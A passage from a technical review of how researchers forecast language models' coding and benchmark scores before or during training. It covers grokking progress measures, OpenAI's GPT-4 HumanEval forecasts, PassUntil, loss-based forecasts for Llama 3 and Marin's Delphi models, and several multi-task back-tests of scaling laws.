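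In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but kept failing on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times.

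The finished network adds numbers by turning each one into angles on a circle, adding the angles by rotation and converting the result back into a number, using waves of five particular frequencies. This finding led to two measures. The first is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the network's output, which falls as the network learns the general method. The second is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, which rises as the network relies less on memory.

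Both measures changed long before the test loss did. The network mostly memorised the training data during its first 1,400 passes through it, then gradually built the general method until about pass 9,400. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, while weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, was removing what the network had memorised.

This measure may be less useful for prediction than it looks, because Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by taking apart the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, says that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism, then look for that mechanism in earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general theory for predicting when the sudden change will come.

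Grokking also differs from ordinary language-model training, where a network may see most of its text only once and so has less chance to memorise it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that see each example once. The networks developed useful features while still scoring poorly on both training and test data, then suddenly mastered the task.

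*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested a warning sign for induction in language models. Induction is the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it, which should help a model reuse a variable name from earlier in a file. After finding an internal precursor to induction in Pythia, an open family of models, the study set its thresholds and predictions in writing before checking them on saved versions of two generations of OLMo, another open family. The precursor appeared before induction in both generations. This was a back-test, since OLMo had already been trained, but it was stricter than usual.

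The precursor didn't show when the ability would appear. In the saved versions of the first OLMo generation, the precursor appeared at 8 billion tokens and the ability at 12 billion, while in those of the second they appeared at 1 billion and 21 billion. Chance may also affect the timing. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), one group of small language models was first trained on synthetic data, and the ability to work out who receives something in a sentence then appeared with only one random seed.

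To get a similar warning for a programming skill, researchers would first have to find its precursor in a model that already has the skill. They could then watch for that precursor while training the next model, but by then the company would already have chosen the design and paid for part of the training run.

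## Forecasts of coding scores made before the large model was tested

A developer can forecast a model's coding score without knowing the mechanism behind it. The developer measures how often small models write working programs, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of the planned model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 while the model was still training, and its forecasts are the best-known evidence that the method can work for a model far larger than any used to fit the curve.

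### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

A developer can train a small model many times and keep the best settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive for that. OpenAI therefore built its training system to behave predictably across model sizes, and compared the final run with forecasts from small runs to gain confidence that the training was working.

In one forecast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on an internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Shortly after the run started, OpenAI fitted the usual power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of the compute, and extended the curve to GPT-4. It describes the forecast as highly accurate and plots GPT-4's loss beside the curve, but gives no figure for the error.

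The other forecasts concerned HumanEval, and here the smaller models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the formula

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where C is training compute, P is a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The left side is the mean negative log pass rate: take the model's pass rate on each problem, take the logarithm, change the sign and average over the problems. A pass rate of 100% contributes 0, a pass rate of 10% contributes 2.3, and a pass rate of 0.1% contributes 6.9. Lower is better, and the measure can distinguish models that nearly always fail.

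The fit uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is minus infinity when the pass rate is zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well the smaller models did on them. If the buckets were equal in size, each had about 25 problems.

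OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information it had before training began. This is slightly weaker than registering them before the run, because staff could have seen how the run was going. OpenAI also published the forecasts and results together, so readers have to trust its account of which came first.

The published graph shows the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's result was very close to the curve. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems, but it doesn't say how much worse. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

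OpenAI doesn't explain the miss on the easiest problems either. One possible reason is that the formula implies the pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows, but even a very capable model may keep failing an easy problem if the description is ambiguous. The way OpenAI sorted problems into buckets may also have contributed. Some problems probably looked easy because the small models did unusually well on them, perhaps because their training data contained similar code, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily have the same advantage.

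The GPT-4 report also includes a task where extrapolation would have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, involves judging whether past bets were sensible. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why the forecast was not a forecast of the benchmark score

OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, whereas the ordinary HumanEval score is the average pass rate itself. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that passes each of them 30% of the time scores 30%, and a model that passes one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time scores 50%. But the average logarithm is −1.20 for both models, because 0.3 × 0.3 equals 0.9 × 0.1. Converting that average back to a pass rate gives e^(−1.20), or 30%. This is the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is never higher than the ordinary average.

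The logarithm also gives a lot of weight to problems that the model almost never solves. If the pass rate on one of the two problems rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the mean negative log pass rate falls by 1.15, but the benchmark score rises by less than 0.05 percentage points. A forecaster can therefore measure steady progress in small models whose scores barely move. The average logarithm is also easier to extrapolate than the average pass rate. If every problem follows OpenAI's formula with the same k, the average logarithm follows it too, while the average pass rate doesn't follow any formula that simple.

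Sorting the problems into buckets by difficulty brings the two averages closer together, because problems in the same bucket have similar pass rates. Forecasting the score on the whole benchmark would still require converting all six forecasts into average pass rates and guessing the results on the 15 excluded problems, which are worth up to 9 points. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the benchmark, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

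The forecast also depends heavily on the slope k. Suppose a model trained with a thousandth of the final compute has a mean negative log pass rate of 3.0, which means a typical pass rate of 5%. With k = 0.20, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies 3.0 by 1000^(−0.20), or about 0.25, which gives 0.75 and a typical pass rate of about 47%. With k = 0.15, the result is 1.06 and the typical pass rate is about 34.5%.

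To choose between these slopes, the forecaster could test a model trained with a tenth of the first model's compute. Its typical pass rate should be 0.9% if k is 0.20, and 1.4% if k is 0.15. A few thousand attempts at each problem would distinguish these rates. More attempts would not correct for an unlucky training run at one of the sizes, or for a slope that changes somewhere in the untested range.

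A good forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score would not have shown how well it would do at other kinds of programming. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and on Codeforces, which runs programming competitions, but it published no forecasts for either. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its Codeforces rating of 392 was below the 5th percentile. OpenAI used the post-trained model for these two tests and the base model for HumanEval.

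### Sampling until a program passes

Because OpenAI disclosed so little about its method, Hu and colleagues tried to make a similar forecast with models they could release. They began with the problem of measuring very low pass rates. A test normally gives the model a fixed number of attempts at each problem. A hundred attempts are enough to measure a pass rate of 20%, but at 0.1% they will usually all fail, so the measured rate will be zero.

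Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling programs until r of them have passed the tests. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimate is 0.05%. The method stops early on easy problems and makes more attempts on hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a HumanEval problem after 10,000 attempts, so a pass rate far below one in 10,000 still looked like zero.

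Programming suits this method because random text almost never passes the tests. On a four-option multiple-choice question, random guessing is right 25% of the time, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

Hu and colleagues derive their formula for the pass rate of a model with N parameters, e^(−cN^(−α)), from the scaling law for loss. The probability that a model produces a given answer is e raised to minus the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens. If those losses all fall as power laws in N with the same exponent, so does their sum. The derivation requires the loss on each token to approach zero as N grows, which they justify by assuming that a good enough model would always pass the problem.

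Taking the negative logarithm gives cN^(−α), which is OpenAI's power law for a single problem, with model size in place of compute. In these experiments the data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly as N², and α corresponds to 2k.

The derivation also assumes that nearly all of the model's successes come from one particular answer, which is usually false for code. Programmers can name a variable `total` or `result`, for example, and a perfect model of their code would split its probability between the two. The loss on that token would then never reach zero, even though the combined probability of all the correct programs could approach 100%. The derivation makes the formula plausible, but only experiments can show whether pass rates follow it, and Hu and colleagues' own theorems describe conditions in which they won't.

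The experiments used two series of seven models each, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The first series was trained only on code, and the second on a mixture in which 27% of the tokens came from the same code collection and most of the rest was general text. In each series, the formula was fitted to the six smaller models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and then used to forecast the pass rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

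The simpler of the two forecasting methods averaged the pass rate over all the problems and fitted one curve. This works badly when problems differ a lot in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded only 0.8% of the time. The easier problem dominates the average at first, but its pass rate soon has little room to rise, while the harder problem's pass rate has barely begun to increase.

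The more careful method was to fit a curve to each problem and average the forecasts. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues forecast the large model's loss on the reference solution and converted it into a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier problems.

| Test | Training data | Measured pass rate | One curve for the test | One curve per problem |
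|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval | code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

On HumanEval, the single curve overestimated the pass rate by 9% in the first series and 21% in the second. The problem-by-problem forecasts missed by 0.05% and 2.9%. These are relative errors on low scores, so even the largest was less than one percentage point.

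Hu and colleagues report an error of 0.05% in their abstract, but much of that accuracy was luck. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 problems, the measured pass rate would have a standard error of up to about 0.0005, more than ten times the gap between 0.05987 and 0.05990. The same method also overestimated the score on Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, by 19%, and the single curve did better on that task. An error of a few percent is probably a fairer summary of the method's accuracy on code.

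Hu and colleagues describe this as a forecast made before training started, but they give no dated record of it. They also trained the small models and the large one for the same study. Readers therefore can't give the forecast more weight than a careful back-test.

### A short step and a long one

The 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in Hu and colleagues' fit, while OpenAI extrapolated at least a thousandfold. The shorter extrapolation is much easier because a forecast with the wrong slope would still look precise, whereas after a thousandfold increase it could be badly wrong. Starting from a mean negative log pass rate of 3.0, the two slopes from the earlier example, k = 0.20 and k = 0.15, give typical pass rates of 8.2% and 7.3% with 2.5 times the compute, and 47% and 34.5% with a thousand times the compute.

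Hu and colleagues give numbers for the whole benchmark, describe their models in full, and include the forecasts that missed. But their best model passes only 6% of the time, so the study doesn't show whether the formula still holds at 60%. OpenAI made forecasts in the range where a model becomes useful, but published the curve for only one bucket of problems.

It is hard to judge from two cases how far such a forecast can reach. In a back-test on Pythia models, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a similar pass-rate law useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, but the errors grew when it included only smaller models. OpenAI extrapolated across a compute gap ten times larger. Its forecast may have held because its training runs were unusually consistent, as it had designed them to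 be, or because the bucket shown on the graph was a favourable one.

### Llama 3 and forecasts that go through the loss

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because of guessing. Meta needed another method when it wanted to forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast in two steps:

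1. Meta trained small models with different amounts of compute and fitted a line relating compute to their loss on the correct answers. Extending the line gave the expected loss of the large model.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. For this it used the small models together with finished models from the older Llama 2 family.

Meta needed the older models because the small ones cover only the bottom of the S-shaped curve. The Llama 2 models had used more compute, so Meta could use them to see where accuracy starts to climb. But Meta had trained them on different data and divided the text into tokens differently, so the forecast assumes that a given loss means the same accuracy in both families. Meta found that the forecast slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy.

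ARC Challenge does not test programming, and a forecast of coding scores would be more sensitive to errors in the first step, predicting the loss. On ARC Challenge, a model only has to prefer the right answer to three others. In a coding test, errors in the predicted loss add up over the whole program. If the prediction is 0.01 too low per token for a 100-token program, the total error is 1, and the formula for exact answers would overstate the pass rate by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

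### What laboratories have registered since

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not seem to have published any such forecast since, though it may still make them privately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, relies on tests during development and before deployment, and these tests can begin only once there is a network to test.

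Commercial secrecy partly explains the lack of published forecasts, but a company could keep a forecast secret and still prove later when it made the forecast. It would only have to publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code that can be used to check the text but doesn't reveal it, and release the text after training.

The clearest public successor comes from Marin, an open project whose members include the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. Marin's Delphi suite is a series of models trained with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description that accompanies one of these models, Marin registered a forecast of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was within 0.2% of the actual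 loss.

*Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts of the loss of the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, while a standard scaling law fitted to 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149. The paper's own method had an average error of 0.009, but this was a back-test. Its error grew as it extrapolated further, from about 0.005 for the runs with 10²¹ and 10²² operations to 0.032 for the run with 10²³.

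*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes another forecast. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before the launch, and the finished model's loss was lower. A lower loss is welcome, but it is still a forecasting error, just as a higher one would be.

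Marin also forecast scores on HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) with a two-step method similar to Meta's. For code, the first step forecasts bits per byte, a version of loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The second step converts this into pass@1 using an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi suite. These outside models are essential because Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations stay near chance on these benchmarks. Marin calls its loss forecast "pre-registered", but doesn't use the word for the benchmark forecasts.

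A re-test by a group that includes Liang suggests this method is fragile. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) applied it to the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K. When they fitted both steps to only the smallest Delphi models, they forecast a score close to zero for the largest, which was off by 16 to 24 points. After adding eleven stronger outside models, they could convert loss to accuracy well. But forecasts from models much smaller than the target were still poor, because the largest Delphi model lies near the steepest part of the S-curve, where a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score.

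They also point out that a company training the most capable base model so far can't use stronger models from anyone else. OpenAI's method avoids this problem because it needs only small models that succeed occasionally.

The alternative that van Adrichem and colleagues propose is to make the test easier until small models can pass it. They do this by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token. Apart from some adjustments for upper and lower limits, their formula is

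$$\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 H$$

where C is here the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the b values are constants fitted to the small models. As C or H grows, accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve. More help has the same effect as more compute, so a small model with a lot of help traces out the part of the curve that a large model would reach alone. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

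Help given to the models has to reveal differences in their ability. In a check where models were simply given the right answer some of the time, all those that had scored zero on the original test produced identical curves, and the forecasts were very poor.

The formula predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, with help from a stronger model and using only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Much of the improvement depended on repeating the small training runs with different random seeds. With only one run for each amount of compute, the average error across different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

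This was another back-test, since Marin had already trained the Delphi models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their forecasts only on maths and exam questions, though a version for code could give the model the first lines of a working function.

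## Checks of scaling predictions across many tasks

OpenAI published GPT-4's curve for one of six buckets of HumanEval problems, and nobody outside the company knows how many other tests it tried to forecast. A published success shows that a method can work, but anyone relying on it also needs to know how often it fails. Several groups have therefore tried similar forecasts on many tests and reported the failures as well as the successes.

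### How to run a back-test

Most of these forecasts are back-tests, and the procedure is simple:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a test and put the models in order of training compute or loss.
2. Hide the scores of the largest models.
3. Fit a curve to the scores that remain.
4. Extend the curve to the hidden models and compare its predictions with their real scores.

Researchers can repeat this while hiding more and more models, which shows how fast the error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

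Studies report prediction errors in different units, which makes them hard to compare. If a curve predicts 30% and the model scores 36%, the miss is 6 percentage points, or 17% of the true score. If the curve predicts 1.5% and the model scores 3%, the miss is 1.5 points, but that is half of the true score. An average miss of two points is therefore impressive when models score 50%, but predictions that far off are nearly worthless when models score 3%.

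### Epoch AI's test on BIG-bench and MMLU

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) back-tested forecasts for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Different companies had trained the models and balanced size against data differently, so Epoch used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating estimated loss to benchmark score.

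Epoch's forecasts of overall benchmark scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew gradually beyond that. When all the models in the fit scored poorly, Epoch could not predict far into a steep rise in scores.

Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to forecast. Epoch predicted more than half of them with less than 10% error, but some forecasts had much larger errors. Many of these were on multiple-choice tasks. A developer who cares about one particular ability can't rely much on the typical error, because the error for that ability may be far larger.

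Overall scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks because some of the errors cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points in random directions, a forecast of the average misses by about 3 points. Errors that all the tasks share, such as a wrong estimate of the large model's loss, don't cancel.

Epoch also forecast how much compute future models would need to pass 80% on BIG-bench, which is roughly human level. It expected them to do so at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but was about 90% confident only at 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much.

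### A tidy curve on 18 tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how many tasks follow a simple law at all. They re-examined results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. The law is

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where y is the score, L is the model's loss on some held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If a task obeys the law, its scores form a straight line when plotted against e^(cL), and a straight line is easy to extend.

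Scores on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely fitted the predicted trend. As models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted curves by shape and did not hide the large models to see whether a forecast would have worked, so their 39% is not the success rate of scaling forecasts, though it is sometimes read that way. A task whose scores stay flat and then climb counts as a failure here, but an S-shaped curve like Epoch's might predict it well once the climb has begun. A straight line can also bend just past the largest model measured. The figure is more useful for estimating how often a developer who picks a task and assumes that the simplest law holds will be wrong, which on this evidence is quite often.

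The trends also depended on which text Lourie, Hu and Cho used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better by one measure of loss and the C4 models by the other.

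Training on code lowers a model's loss on code, but probably does much less for its ability to finish a story, which HellaSwag tests. If HellaSwag scores are plotted against loss on code, the RedPajama models score lower than expected for their loss. A forecaster could make the opposite mistake by predicting coding scores from loss on ordinary web text.

Small differences in how researchers run a test also matter. Ten of the tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, who used some of the same training collections. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and closely followed a scaling law in the other. The studies differed in model architecture, question format and number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the Magnusson models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie, Hu and Cho had to leave one task out of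 the comparison because a widely used testing program had shipped with the wrong answers for it.

They acknowledge that better techniques may fix some of this, as happened with training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult and is now routine.

### GPT-4's formula on school maths

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued that strict scoring creates many apparent jumps, later worked with Noam Levi on *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, which back-tests a version of OpenAI's formula. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and saved versions of the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their formula is

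$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_k + A_k\,C^{-\alpha_k}$$

where C is training compute and the other three quantities are constants fitted separately for each number of attempts k. It differs from OpenAI's in two ways. It takes the logarithm of the average pass rate, not the average of the logarithms, and it includes a floor, E, that more compute can't remove.

The target was the largest finished model, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² operations. With one attempt or a hundred attempts per problem, the prediction error levelled off at around 10% once the fit included models with a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute before the error levelled off.

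That 10% is an error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so its practical meaning depends on how good the model is. The forecast could be anywhere from 47% to 54% for a model with a true pass rate of 50%, and from 1.4% to 3.0% for one with a true pass rate of 2%.

The fitted floor, E, can mislead when the curve is extrapolated to more compute. For a single attempt, E was about 2. Taken literally, this implies that no amount of extra compute would get such a model past e^(−2), or 13.5%, on GSM8K. The largest Delphi model scores 25.9% with about five times the compute of the largest Pythia model. Delphi's data and training recipe are different, so this doesn't refute the fit, but I would not plan a training run around that ceiling.

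The study also tried a formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. It fit the small models' results more closely but predicted the largest model's results no better.

A third formula replaces compute with the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions. Its fitted constants were far more stable than those of the other formulas, and hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the others, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. But the formula needs the large model's probabilities as an input. Before training, a forecaster would have to predict those too, and any error would carry over into the predicted pass rate.

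The study tested GPT-4's formula on mathematics, not code, using one benchmark and one family of models. It used versions saved partway through training instead of separate finished runs, which probably made the forecasts worse. It also does not show how much OpenAI gained by sorting its problems into buckets.

### Back-tests that include code

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give the most direct evidence on programming. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments, on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They then fitted

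$$-\ln Q = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where Q is the ordinary benchmark score, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. This has the same shape as OpenAI's law, but it forecasts the number that people actually quote.

They fitted the law to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they did the same with Caballero and colleagues' formula, allowing one break. These are some of the average misses, in percentage points:

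| Test | Simple law | Law with one break |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP (harder Python problems) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The simple law's error was 5% of the true score on HumanEval and 13% on LBPP, where the models score much lower. A second formula predicts pass@k from compute and the number of attempts. When fitted to smaller runs with at most 32 attempts, it was off by an average of 2.8 points on the remaining HumanEval results.

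Krajewski and colleagues also tested the two-step method that Meta used for Llama 3, which predicts a loss and then converts it into a score. The simple law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, while those from two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Any error in the predicted loss carries into the second step, which adds its own error. On ARC Challenge, one two-step version fit the smaller models better than the law with a break did but extrapolated less accurately.

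These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. All the models shared a training recipe, the target was never more than 6.7 times larger, and the fit left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. When they trained a second series of models on C4 alone, the laws still held on eight general tests, but the models did no better than chance at code and maths, so the earlier HumanEval curve would not have predicted their coding performance.

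### Predicting one test from other tests

Few people outside the large companies can afford 130 training runs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including HumanEval, and found that three numbers per model account for about 97% of the variation in those scores. These numbers roughly measure general ability, reasoning and programming.

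Their method has two parts:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

S stands for the three numbers, C is training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function. The constants α and β depend on the task and are the same for every model family. θ and ν depend on the family f, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Each tenfold increase in compute raised general ability about four times as much in Meta's Llama 2 family as in its older OPT family. Compute therefore predicts ability poorly when a forecaster mixes models from different developers.

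On four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the method predicted strong models' performance from weak models' results much more accurately than predictions based on compute. For two-digit multiplication, the typical error fell from about 35 points to 10. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and reports that their predictions held up when checked that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, which is stronger evidence than a back-test.

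Agent tasks are more relevant to software development. Ruan and colleagues hid the top tenth of models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and predicted their scores from those of the weaker models. The typical error was about 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight of any benchmark in both predictions, which is surprising because it only tests writing short functions. However, the predictions were tested on only two hidden models for AgentBench and one for AgentBoard.

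The prediction also starts from the strong model's own scores on simple benchmarks, so a developer has to train GPT-4 and run HumanEval on it before using the formula to predict how well GPT-4 performs as an agent. To make the prediction before training, the developer would need to forecast those scores from compute within one model family. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't translate directly to decisions about pre-training.

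### Watching a model read an expert's solution

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be good at predicting the tokens of a correct solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution given the tokens before it, for example whether the right token is among its top five guesses. The paper combines 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

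They used these metrics to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning tests, choosing the combination of metrics without looking at the two tests they were trying to predict. The rank correlation with the models' true order averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. On USACO, a set of olympiad programming problems, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.25. Loss on web text therefore only weakly predicts which finished model programs best, at least when the models come from different families and had different post-training.

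Ranking models is easier than predicting their scores. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a single 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as many steps. On average, the predictions were off by 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, though the proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. None of the ten tests involved programming, and the study included no agent tasks.

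*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of other models to predict how a model's accuracy will develop. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve. However, it needs the early part of a model's accuracy record, so like the 18-fold forecast, it can help a company decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

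### Small models that nobody tuned properly

Some scaling laws fail simply because researchers try too few training settings. Nicholas Lourie, who led the count of 46 tasks, later worked with a different group on *Small-Scale Experiments*, the study in which a scaling law for loss appeared only after the researchers tried hundreds of training settings at each model size. They explain this by showing that small models are much more sensitive to training settings. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% with 134 million.

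At those rates, four random attempts would find a good setting 73% of the time for the larger model but only 28% of the time for the smaller one, which would need 16 attempts to reach 73%. Giving every size the same four attempts will therefore tend to make the small models look worse than they are and the curve through them look too steep. Tuning the small models better takes relatively little compute, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

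How the researchers counted parameters made little difference, although people in this field have long argued about it. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training, however, cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

Even well-tuned small models did not allow reliable predictions for much larger ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time using a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. For large enough models, the predicted loss depends almost entirely on the floor, and the estimates of the floor varied greatly.

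They ran into this problem when comparing two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The older design would eventually overtake the newer one, at sizes they hadn't tested, if each had its own floor, but the newer design would stay ahead if both shared a floor. Both forecasts were based on the same training runs, and they could not tell from the small models which assumption was right. They preferred the newer design mainly because it was ahead at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune.

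### Equal loss and equal ability

The comparison relies on the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities. Part of the evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which examined more than 6,000 saved versions of models. A simple curve used a model's loss on its training data to predict how well it would do on test data. The curve moved when the training data changed, but hardly moved with changes to the model's size, its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) or its training settings. Even Mamba, which is not a transformer, followed almost the same curve as the Llama design. Lourie and colleagues checked whether their two designs also had similar abilities at the same loss, and found that the accuracies of both followed the same trend on several easy tests.

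Suppose that models trained on a given data mixture solve 20% of HumanEval problems when their loss is 2.0. An engineer who invents an architecture that needs less compute, and expects a model with it to reach a loss of 2.0 on the same mixture, can predict before training the model that it will score about 20%.

Now suppose the company plans a much larger model and correctly forecasts a loss of 1.8. If no model trained on this data has reached 1.8, the company can't tell from the loss alone whether the score will be 30% or 60%. It has to extend the link between loss and score beyond the models already tested, which has all the difficulties of extrapolating a score.

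The condition about data is also hard to meet. Companies change their training data between generations, often to improve a particular skill such as programming. After each change, the old relationship between loss and ability no longer holds. Lourie and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limitation of their approach, which can help researchers improve a model but not its data.

### Why the studies disagree

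The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores and measured how far off the predictions were, while Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether a curve had one particular shape, so the same task could pass one check and fail the other.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and trained on data that included code and maths, so their models improved steadily on the benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues used a broader set of 46 tasks and did not match their training data to them. Popular benchmarks may also be unusually predictable, because researchers tend to stop using tests on which better models don't score higher.

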